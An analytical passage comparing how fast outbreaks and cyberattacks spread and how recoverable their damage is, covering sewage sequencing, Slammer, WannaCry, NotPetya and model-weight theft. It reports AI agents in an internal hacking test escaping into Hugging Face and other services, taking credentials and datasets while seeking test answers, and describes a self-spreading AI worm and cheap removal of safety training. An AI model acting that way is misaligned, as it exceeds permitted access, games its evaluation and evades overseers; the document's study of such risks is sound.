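These calculations count time from when an outbreak is large enough to detect. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how large an outbreak must be to be detected by sequencing sewage. Using data from 481 samples in four earlier studies, they compared the amount of each virus in the sewage with estimates of how many local people had it.

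In a week when 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, the virus would make up about one in 4 million of the genetic fragments sequenced in the most sensitive study, and one in 2.6 billion in the least sensitive. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap. Grimm and colleagues then calculated the yearly cost, at one site, of collecting 100 fragments of a similar virus before it had infected a given share of the population.

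| Method | Cost to detect by 1% infected | Cost to detect by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything, two more sensitive studies | $144,000 and $271,000 | $2.0 million and $7.9 million |
| Reading everything, least sensitive study | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Enriching the sample for known respiratory viruses | $69,100 and $101,000 | $69,100 and $287,000 |

Detecting a virus when it has infected 0.01% of people instead of 1% gains about 20 days if infections double every three days, since growing a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings. In a sewer system that serves a million people, 0.01% is 100 people, the starting point of the example above. Enrichment makes this affordable by concentrating genetic material from a chosen panel of viruses, but it may make viruses outside the panel harder to find, and an engineered virus might be one of them. Viruses that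 spread through feces are cheaper to detect, and detecting a norovirus-like one at the 1% level would cost at most $141,000 a year.

CASPER now sequences deeply enough to test some of this. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people, about 4% of Americans. Each sample yielded around a billion pairs of reads. If CASPER's methods are as sensitive as those of the two better studies, it should detect a COVID-like virus once between 0.4% and 1.7% of people have caught it. If they are only as sensitive as those of the worst study, the virus would run out of people to infect before CASPER detected it.

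Some results are much better than that. SecureBio reports finding a single measles case in a sewer system that serves more than a million people, though it notes that nobody knows how many cases its sites missed. Lungfish (2026), a group that shares sewage data with health departments, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case there. But a few matching fragments can identify measles because it is a known virus. A new virus needs stronger evidence, which is why Grimm and colleagues assumed 100 fragments. Telling related strains apart is harder still. *Early-Season Detection of Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K in Wastewater, Colorado, USA, 2025–2026* reports that only 112 of 649 sequenced samples contained enough of the relevant flu gene.

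Researchers can also sequence samples from people. SecureBio's team in Boston had collected over 16,000 nasal swabs by March 2026, about 12,000 of them that winter, or about 500 a week if the season lasted 24 weeks. Even if the sequencing never missed a virus, the team would have a 95% chance of detecting an infection in a week's swabs only once about 0.6% of the people sampled were infected. To have the same chance at 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 swabs a week. Hospitals can sample sick people, who are more likely to carry something unusual, but a patient may not arrive until a week or two after infection.

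Wuhan's doctors probably noticed the outbreak sooner than any of these systems would have. There were 27 known patients at the time. Even if the true number of infections was a hundred times higher, that was about 0.025% of the city's 11 million people. A sewage system that needed 0.4% of people to be infected would have raised the alarm about 12 days later. Sewage sequencing is more useful against a virus that spreads for weeks before it makes anyone noticeably ill. Since 2020, it has mostly helped with COVID-19 by tracking variants. In the US, it detected BA.2.86 in several states within weeks of the variant's first identification in August 2023.

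### Two worms, two kinds of delay

Computer worms can spread too fast for people to respond in time. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Its spread slowed after about three minutes only because it had clogged the networks it was using.

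Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was fast for a human response. Blocking was unusually easy because little important traffic used the same channel as the worm. It eased the congestion but came too late to prevent the infections. At Slammer's initial rate, an hour was long enough for more than 400 doublings, and 17 are enough to get from one machine to 75,000. The earlier worm Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so it would have roughly tripled during an hour's delay.

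Slammer carried no code designed to do damage, yet it disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call center. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defenses could respond to a worm that fast. But Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, so the most important delay was in installing it.

WannaCry, the ransomware worm that spread on May 12, 2017, left people slightly more time to respond. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The attack began in the morning, and that evening a security researcher registered an internet domain whose name was in the worm's code. The worm was built to stop locking computers if that domain existed. Sophos, a security company, reports that the researchers were following a routine procedure and triggered this kill switch by accident. A few later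 variants used other domains, and researchers stopped them the same way.

Defenders can't count on an attacker to include a kill switch, but as with Slammer, they already had a better remedy in patching. England's health service had received alerts about patching in March and April, and all of its organizations that WannaCry infected were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The National Audit Office also said that managing firewalls better would have protected them even without the patch.

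### Worms that adapt

Patching was enough to stop earlier worms because each exploited a fixed set of flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that still holds when a language model chooses how to attack each machine. In 15 seven-day runs, an AI-driven worm spread without human intervention through an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them (62%). It also took control of machines through flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

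The worm spread much more slowly than Slammer, taking about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies could try again. Growth was roughly linear at first, at about three new machines a day. At that rate, a defender who takes twice as long to respond loses about twice as many machines, so delay does far less damage than it would under exponential growth. The network had only 33 machines, too few to show whether this pattern would continue in a network of thousands.

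The conditions also favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, any machine could reach any other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. The researchers supplied much of the computing power, and they say the worm may have spread faster than a real attacker could have managed at first. The experiment shows that such a worm can work, but it gives little idea of how one would fare against a company that was defending itself.

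Guan and colleagues recommend using similar AI to find weaknesses first, patching faster, and dividing networks so that one compromised machine can't reach all the others. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines worms that pass between AI agents through the files they read, and proposes a defense. Such a worm could spread through a service-based defense if its services read one another's files.

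### Repairing machines and people

Pandemics are harder to handle than worms because defenders can do less afterward, even though a virus goes through far fewer doublings before they respond. The virus in the example doubles ten times in thirty days, while an hour was hundreds of doubling times for Slammer.

Administrators can disconnect, reinstall and patch machines in bulk. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, which existed only in memory, but the machine could be reinfected until it was patched. After WannaCry, five English hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and four days later only two hospitals were still doing so.

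A lockdown is the nearest equivalent for people, but it can't be complete because people still need food and care and live with their families. Vaccines, masks and cleaner air have to reach each person separately, and they can't help anyone who has already died.

Switching machines off also disrupts work. WannaCry locked 34 English hospital trusts out of their devices, and another 46 reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Shutting down only some machines may also fail against an adaptive worm, since the remaining copies could reinfect machines that had been cleaned but not secured.

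### Which side AI speeds up

After a release, AI mostly helps detection, because a virus's doubling time depends on its biology and on how people behave. SecureBio gives suspicious sequences to AI models for a first review, which has cut the work of its human reviewers by about 80%. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) set a goal of analyzing new data from start to finish in under an hour. If cases double every three days, each day saved reduces them by about a fifth. But AI can do little about shipping and sequencing times, and even less about a government that hesitates. For pandemics, it offers defenders a modest gain in speed, which doesn't offset any help it gives attackers before the release.

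AI speeds up both worm attacks and the defense against them. Guan and colleagues expect their worm's five-day pace to quicken as models and hardware improve, and they warn that such worms could exploit newly published flaws before most organizations install the patches. Defenders have the most to gain by shortening that interval. The patch that would have stopped Slammer came out six months before the worm did, and the one for WannaCry about two months before. If AI tools could test and install patches within a day, attackers would lose most of that time. It is unclear how far companies would trust AI to change their systems without a person checking.

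The quantity to measure is D ÷ T, the number of doublings before containment. For worms, researchers could repeat Guan and colleagues' experiment on a larger network with AI defenders that watch for intrusions, isolate machines and install patches. They would count how many machines the worm captures before the defenders contain it. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network, so others could repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the count kept falling, AI would be helping defenders more than attackers. The larger network would also show whether the worm's growth becomes exponential, which matters because there is no doubling time to measure otherwise.

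For viruses, T is hard to change, so exercises should measure D. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024) flushed harmless bacteria down a toilet in a Danish district of 36,000 people and sampled the sewage at the treatment plant for seven hours (*Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*). They were measuring sensitivity and knew when to look. A health agency could arrange a similar release without telling its laboratories, vary the amount, and record how long each step took, ending when an official who could order a response answered the phone.

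## Which cyber losses can be repaired and which cannot

Administrators could clean and restart the machines that Slammer and WannaCry infected, and many people think nearly all cyber damage can be repaired in a similar way. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke called much of the damage that cyberwar might do "in all likelihood temporary". Shutting down power grids or airports could cost a country a great deal, but he expected engineers to fix most of the damage quickly and fairly cheaply. Breaking Defense (2013) quoted Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict, as saying that it's easy to take a target down but "very hard to make it stay down". Even Stuxnet, malware that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility, only delayed Iran's program.

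Gartzke used Pearl Harbor to explain why this matters. If Japan's bombs in 1941 had only disabled American ships for a few days or weeks, Japan would have enraged a stronger country that soon had its whole fleet back. The attack would have made sense only as the prelude to an invasion. He concluded that cyberattacks mostly help states that can follow up with physical force.

Gartzke was writing about the balance of power between states, and he said explicitly that temporary damage still does harm. Nobody can recover a month of lost output, but he thought such losses shouldn't affect a government's later decisions much, because they are already sunk. For a company, that lost output may be most of the harm. His view that attackers gain little from temporary damage also fits armies better than criminals, since ransomware gangs make their money by offering to end the damage.

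Security engineers usually ask whether an attack has destroyed a system's availability, its integrity (freedom from tampering), or the confidentiality of the data it holds. Gartzke's claim is strongest for availability. Victims can usually restore integrity too, if they have a clean copy and can tell what changed, but they cannot restore confidentiality once it is lost.

### Five weeks at Jaguar Land Rover, five days at Hugging Face

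On September 1, 2025, a cyberattack halted production at Jaguar Land Rover's UK factories. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR begins phased restart after six-week cyber siege*, the restart began on October 8 with an engine plant in Wolverhampton. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* estimated that the attack affected about 5,000 businesses and that full recovery would not come until January 2026.

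The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that grades cyberattacks by severity, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the country between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reported that this made it the most expensive cyberattack in British history, though the Centre rated it only 3 out of 5 for severity. Analysts had put losses during the shutdown at about £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks, which is around an eighth of the Centre's best estimate of £1.9 billion. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, but the gap suggests that counting the days a factory stands idle misses most of the cost.

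The British government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company's suppliers in business. Restarting a car factory doesn't bring back a small parts maker that ran out of cash during the shutdown, so the guarantee was a way to stop a recoverable loss from causing permanent ones. Attacks on two British retailers, M&S and the Co-op, cost less. Insurance Times reports that the Centre put their combined cost at £270 million to £440 million.

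The best-documented intrusion by AI agents ended much sooner. It targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13, 2026. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published a week after the attack began, that the intruder had reached several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets, and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. By then it had rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline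 of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said they used one as a relay, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. It also found a few more accounts that had been accessed in other tests. Reporters named the cloud company Modal Labs as another victim, but Hugging Face clarified that the agents had reached a customer's code running on Modal's platform, not Modal's own systems.

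Within about a week, Hugging Face got its machines back and confirmed that its public files were intact, which supports Gartzke. But the agents were looking for the answers to a test. An attacker with the same access who wanted to wreck the company would have behaved differently, and nobody knows how long the repairs would then have taken. Hugging Face also could not undo the copying of its internal datasets.

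The victim was also unusually well prepared. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and other AI tools went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. According to Reuters, OpenAI's staff did not begin to see signs that an agent had escaped the test until the weekend of July 18–19, five days after the attack was over.

### Companies that couldn't do the same

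Most companies have nothing like Hugging Face's resources. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call the ones that lag furthest behind "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. The UK government found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

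Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been close to rational. Skilled attackers are scarce, and attacking a small firm often isn't worth their time. As an invented example, suppose a break-in takes $5,000 of skilled labor and has a 5% chance of yielding $50,000. The expected return is $2,500, so the attacker goes elsewhere. If AI cuts the labor to $500, the same firm becomes a good target even though its defenses are no weaker.

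These firms tend to raise their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Learning from failure in this way makes a domain recoverable, but only for firms that stay in business.

The survey figures cover prevention but not recovery time. Still, firms that can't install a patch in two weeks are unlikely to be able to rebuild their networks in one. Many would have to hire outside specialists, so their recovery time would depend on how many other firms needed the same help. If specialists can restore 100 firms a month and attackers hit 80, nobody waits long. If attackers hit 120, the queue grows by 20 firms a month, and after a year a new victim waits more than two months for help, even though each attack is no harder to repair than before.

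### Secrets

Lohn notes that calling the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible may understate the value of steadily collecting information. Gartzke made a similar exception for espionage, which he thought was by far the most convincing way the internet might transform political conflict.

The standard example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. In 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had copied background-check files on about 21.5 million people, along with the fingerprints of 5.6 million. American officials blamed China. Murphy and Stone cite an account that traces the breach partly to the agency's "internal politics and bureaucracy", so a trailing-edge organization was holding some of the government's most sensitive files.

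After the 2015 breach of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, the agency could replace its computers but not the stolen fingerprints or personal histories. The background-check forms list relatives, foreign contacts, debts and some medical history, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know before trying to recruit someone. Congress ordered at least ten years of identity protection for the victims, which helps if a thief opens a credit card in someone's name but does very little against spies. The files lose value only as the people in them retire, and someone who was 30 in 2015 might work until 2050.

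Gartzke gave some reasons not to exaggerate such losses. A spy agency has to find the important facts among masses of trivia, and acting on what it learns may alert the victim. The second point still holds. The first is weaker than it was in 2013 because AI systems can now read huge numbers of documents cheaply, so a trove that was too big to use when it was stolen may be usable today.

Encrypted messages can also become readable years after a thief copies them. Anyone who can tap a cable can store the encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt it. Even without quantum computers, American codebreakers who collected Soviet telegrams in the 1940s found a flaw in how the Soviets had encrypted them and kept deciphering them until 1980.

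The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when to worry. Let x be the number of years the information has to stay secret, y the number of years it will take to switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and z the number of years until an attacker has such a computer. Some secrets will come out too early if

x + y > z

Suppose the switch to quantum-resistant encryption takes 7 years, and a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 15. Business plans that matter for 5 years are safe, since 5 + 7 is less than 15. Medical records that should stay private for 25 years aren't, because a record sent just before the switch is complete would need protection until year 32, and attackers who saved a copy could read it from year 15.

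No one knows when quantum computers will be able to decrypt the copied traffic, and storing everything would be expensive, so an eavesdropper has to choose whose traffic to keep. The victim never learns that the copying happened and has nothing to repair. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but adopting them protects only what people send afterward.

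These losses are bad for the people involved, but they don't make computer security an irreversible domain in the sense that matters for the single domain theorem. The United States carried on after 2015. A society can absorb many stolen secrets, unless one of them provides the means to do irreversible damage.

### What a thief gets with a stolen model

Model weights may be that kind of secret. A leading developer spends heavily on training to produce them, and they are stored as a file. Whoever copies the file can run the model on their own hardware, train it further for their own purposes, and study it for weaknesses that might also be exploitable in the original. The developer still has its copy, so it may not notice the theft.

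Most of a model's safeguards run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. When people use a model through a company's website, the company can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The stolen weights do include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but that is easy to remove. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. OpenAI runs some of its own tests without the filters and with refusals reduced, which is how its agents were operating in July. A thief could run a stolen model the same way.

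After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype. A developer can take a model out of use this way only while it controls every copy.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but it could not recover those that people had already downloaded. No disaster followed. The model was weak by today's standards, and hardly anyone would want to steal it now.

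In 2024, a team led by Sella Nevo at the research organization RAND defined five security levels for protecting AI model weights. Each level should stop most operations by a certain class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
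| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo's team thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would take at least five years to achieve, probably with government help. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but said the standard did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. That is somewhere near level 3. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as targets for models with dangerous abilities. *AI 2027*, an outside forecasting scenario published in April 2025, rated security lower. It put its fictional leading developer at level 2 in early 2026, with defense against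 states "barely on the horizon".

None of these is a test result, though the July incident is a real event. It wasn't encouraging, because a leading developer was slow to see what its own agents were doing outside its network. Copying weights out is a different problem, but stopping it also depends on somebody noticing unusual traffic in time.

Anthropic has adopted a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Like a bank's hold on a payment, the limit gives monitors time to interrupt the theft.

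Without such delays, the one-gap argument applies to weights almost literally, because no later improvement in security gets a stolen copy back.

### Does the copy go stale?

A thief can keep a stolen AI model forever, but the owner's lead over other developers is temporary anyway. The best argument for worrying less about theft is that models age quickly, and other developers soon publish equally good ones for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This is a fair proxy for how far open models trail closed ones, because most of the leading Chinese models are downloadable and the leading American ones aren't. When Epoch compared open and closed models directly in late 2025, it estimated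 a lag of only about three months.

On these figures, a company that steals a rival's best model gains a few months. It might extend that gain by using the stolen model to help train its own next one, but it would have to keep stealing to stay ahead. It would also need a large number of chips to run the model for millions of customers.

Someone who wants to use the model to do harm cares whether it is good enough for the job. A model that can guide a group through making a dangerous pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years, when it is obsolete as a product. A group that wants advice needs only one running copy.

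Hacking is an intermediate case. A stolen model's ability to find software flaws should lose value as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. This works well for Google but badly for the two-thirds of British businesses that have no policy of installing patches within two weeks, so an old model could stay dangerous to them for years. Biological vulnerabilities have no comparably quick fix.

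The open-model lag also complicates this argument. If a downloadable model with the same dangerous ability would have appeared seven months later anyway, the theft only brought the danger forward by seven months. Suppose that uncontrolled copies of a model add 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe. Seven extra months then add about 0.6%. If nobody would ever have published such a model, the theft adds nearly 10% over ten years. Whether stolen weights are a permanent loss for society therefore depends a lot on what other developers release, and guarding weights more closely makes little long-term difference if somebody else publishes an equivalent model.

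People who favor open models can also argue that defenders need them. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also kept stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines. This benefit matters in cybersecurity, where most damage can be repaired, but it is a much less persuasive argument for openly releasing abilities that help with pathogens, where one successful attacker could do more harm than many helpful users could make up for.

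On this view, theft of model weights is the main exception to the rule that cyber losses are recoverable. The theft itself hurts one company, but any permanent damage would come in biology or some other field where a capable model makes a catastrophe easier to cause.

### How much of cyber risk is recoverable?

The record of recoveries comes largely from famous victims. Jaguar Land Rover had government support, and Hugging Face had its own AI security tools. A better record would start from a random sample of attacked organizations, including small ones, and note how long each took to reopen, how long it took to get back to normal, and whether it closed for good. The Cyber Monitoring Centre already estimates costs for the largest British attacks. If even one small firm in twenty never reopened, it would be wrong to call much cyber damage temporary, though society as a whole would still recover.

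Such a register should also list what the attackers copied, because a victim can be back at work within a week while the stolen information can stay sensitive for decades. Investigators can't easily measure what that information is worth to the thief, but they can record how long it will stay sensitive.

To test how well they protect model weights, developers could let outside testers try to steal a dummy file the size of a real model, without warning the security team. The exercise would measure how often defenders stop the transfer before it finishes, and how large an attacking operation they can stop. Repeating it with AI agents as the testers would show whether defenses are improving as fast as attackers are.

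The open-model lag should also be measured differently. Epoch's figures cover general ability, but the relevant lag here is the time until anyone can download a model that, with its safety training removed, gives substantial help with a pathogen or a major cyberattack. If that lag is also a few months, protecting weights gives defenders a short time to prepare, and they should decide now how to use it. If developers of open models hold back those abilities, the lag could be many years, and a single theft would be much closer to a permanent loss.

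## Whether an attack can destroy the means of recovery

Hugging Face rebuilt within about a week because the attack left it with clean software, working AI tools and staff who could still reach one another. A loss that victims could normally repair may become permanent if an attack, or several at once, removes what the repairs depend on.

### A threshold for recovery

A small model shows how this could happen. Let x be the share of a system, such as a country's infrastructure, that is out of action. With everything working, crews could repair m percentage points of damage a week. But the crews need power, phones and fuel, which come from the same system, so suppose they manage only m × (1 − x). Meanwhile another b points fail every week because batteries run flat, neglected machines break or the attacker keeps attacking. The damage changes each week by

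b − m × (1 − x)

It shrinks only if x is below

1 − b ÷ m

If m is 10 points a week and b is 4, both invented numbers, the threshold is 60%. The table shows how the system changes from four starting points with these values.

| Damage at the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50% | Full repair after 19 weeks |
| 59% | Full repair after 43 weeks |
| 61% | Total failure after 39 weeks |
| 70% | Total failure after 15 weeks |

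A system can survive either of two attacks that each do 35% damage, and crews would repair the damage from one in about ten weeks. If both land on the same day, the damage is 70% and the system runs down. If the second comes three weeks after the first, the total reaches about 62%, which is still too much. With one more week of repairs between them, the total would stay just under 60%.

The threshold exists only because damage continues. Without continuing damage (b = 0), the system recovers from anything short of total destruction, so it matters a great deal whether an attacker can keep undoing the repairs.

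Nobody has measured m or b for a whole country, and the model is harsher than reality in two ways. Crews can start with whatever the other repairs need, instead of repairing things at random. And b would probably fall as fewer things remained to break, so a society might settle at a poorer level instead of collapsing completely.

The model also treats all damage alike, though some repairs depend on one thing that has no substitute. Losing it can stop repairs even when most of the system is intact, as nearly happened at the shipping company Maersk.

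### The copy that survived NotPetya

*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) traces Maersk's infection to a computer in Odessa, Ukraine, that ran tax software. Attackers whom US intelligence linked to Russia had planted the malware in the software's updates. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted a redesign of the company's network security, but it didn't count toward IT executives' pay and nobody carried it out. The undivided network let NotPetya spread from Ukraine to offices around the world on June 27, 2017. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief a year after the attack, said the malware did most of its damage within seven minutes.

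NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy data, though it displayed a ransom demand. It hit Maersk, which ran 76 ports and had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The attack shut down 17 of the ports and the booking tools that brought in most of the company's shipping revenue.

Maersk's staff found backups for most of the individual servers, but they couldn't find a working domain controller, one of about 150 servers that held the directory of users and controlled who could access what. Without the directory they had no easy way to get at the logistics data. The company had set up the controllers to restore one another, and nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that the index to the backups was also on an infected server, according to Adam Banks, a former Maersk security chief who led the response.

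After calling hundreds of offices, the team found one intact controller in West Africa, where a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya could reach it. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to the UK. Banks and Powell place the controller in Lagos, and Banks recalls that the company jet collected the drive.

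If each of the 150 controllers had independently had a 99% chance of being destroyed, there would have been a 78% chance that at least one survived. But they were all on one network, so their failures weren't independent, and the one that survived had been disconnected by accident. A single copy deliberately kept offline would have protected the means of recovery better than the other 149 did.

Accounts of how long the rebuilding took differ, probably because people had different end points in mind:

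- Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job that would normally take six months, as Ti Insight reported.
- Powell said that restoring the directory alone took nine days and that companies should aim for 24 hours.
- Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for the whole technology estate. The consulting firm worked on the recovery.
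- Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and Banks at three.

The cost estimates differ as well. Snabe's was $250 million to $300 million, while Banks gave $700 million before lost revenue.

Banks estimated that the surviving copy saved as much as four weeks, so without it Maersk might have needed four months instead of three. The estimate is one participant's judgment eight years later, but it suggests that the company would have survived a longer, more expensive recovery. Employees were already taking orders through WhatsApp and personal email, and Snabe said that they handled 80% of the usual volume by hand. Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) still showed revenue up 13% for the year.

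Maersk also had plenty of help. Banks said that Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, and that companies NotPetya had missed lent him engineers. Deloitte counts just over 130 of its own staff, so the larger number may include people who helped only briefly. When shops couldn't supply enough USB sticks to carry clean software to every office, the team sent the software over Microsoft's, IBM's and Deloitte's networks. If NotPetya had disabled those networks too, Banks's estimate of four extra weeks would probably have been far too low.

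### Attacks on backups

Criminals now deliberately destroy the means of recovery. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that ransomware groups shifted in 2025 toward attacking backups, login services, and the software that manages virtual machines. The groups usually keep a key that would restore the files, so victims can still recover, but only by paying the ransom.

Survey evidence doesn't yet show a collapse in recovery. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 56% of them. Of those victims, 66% restored data from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. Only 2% got no data back.

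Organizations often recover only part of their data after an attack. The backup company Veeam found that only 28% of organizations fully restored their data and that the average victim recovered 72% of what the attack affected, according to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* (2026). Nine in ten security leaders had believed they could recover quickly.

The recovery times in the Sophos survey also look better than they are. It found that 55% of victims recovered within a week, but that includes the 44% whose data the attackers never encrypted. If all of that 44% recovered within a week, only about a fifth of the victims with encrypted data did. Sophos and Veeam both sell products in this market, and a survey of working IT managers can't include companies that closed.

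### Eight days without Kyivstar

On December 12, 2023, an attack that sought no ransom disrupted service for about 24 million users of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Illia Vitiuk, the cybersecurity chief of Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had been inside since at least May and had "completely destroyed the core" of the network, wiping thousands of virtual servers and computers, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Russian Hackers Breached Telecom Giant Months Ahead of Cyberattack* (2024). EMEA Tribune's *SBU cybersecurity chief* reports that the company denied losing any computers or servers.

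Both sides may have had reasons to distort the truth. Kyivstar's chief executive said that service was fully restored by December 20. If Vitiuk was right, a wealthy operator can rebuild a destroyed core in eight days during a war, but if the company was right, we can learn little from the case about rebuilding from nothing.

The damage also caused problems with air raid alerts and with some of a large bank's cash machines and payment terminals, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian hackers infiltrated Kyivstar networks since at least May 2023*. But many customers bought SIM cards from Ukraine's other mobile operators. Losing every operator at once would have been much worse, partly because the engineers repairing the networks need to call one another.

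### Starting a grid from nothing

The electric grid is a clear physical example of a system that needs its own output to recover. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators carry out a black start, beginning with a few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants. They use that power to start larger stations, and they reconnect customers in small blocks because a mismatch between supply and demand could shut everything down again.

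Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on April 28, 2025, after a voltage surge, not an attack, blacked out nearly the whole mainland of both countries. Operators used hydroelectric plants and drew power from France and Morocco. They restored Portugal's transmission grid around midnight and Spain's by about four the next morning. The recovery is encouraging, but the equipment was undamaged and the neighboring countries had electricity to spare.

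Crews restoring a power grid rely on communications that themselves need power. During the Iberian blackout, mobile service faded as the batteries at phone masts ran down. Grid operators keep their own phone lines and backup generators for this reason, but the fuel eventually runs out, so a restart gets harder the longer it takes.

People can sometimes restore a system by hand after an attack disables the tools normally used to recover it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and disabled some of the equipment that operators used to control the grid remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours. Utilities lose this fallback if they remove the manual switches or stop training people to use them.

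Broken equipment takes far longer to fix than a grid that has only been switched off. Large power transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order. The US Energy Department put the wait at five to 16 months in 2014. In 2024, a council that advises the president on infrastructure reported 80 to 210 weeks (about 18 to 48 months). The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimated an average of 128 weeks (about 29 months) in 2025.

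Spares can prevent that delay until they run out. Suppose a country keeps 30 spare transformers. If it loses ten, crews can replace them all in weeks or months. If it loses 50, the last 20 replacements will take more than two years to arrive, unless other countries lend some. American utilities already share spares, and in a 2012 trial a team moved specially designed emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week. Cyberattacks usually leave such equipment intact, so this delay is mainly a concern with physical attacks.

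AI could speed up many repairs. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue for designing AI-assisted security to recover efficiently instead of seeking perfect protection, with AI agents doing some of the work. But the agents also need electricity, networks and working logins. A utility whose repair agents run only in a distant data center might lose them during an attack, as Maersk lost its directory.

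### Rebuilding with help and without it

Skeptics have good historical reasons to doubt that societies run down in this way. Part of Hiroshima's tram line reopened three days after the atomic bomb. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most of Japan's bombed cities had regained their rank by size within about 15 years. Ukraine's grid has survived attacks intended to prevent its repair. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of the country's generating capacity in 2022–23, yet the system kept running, with rationing.

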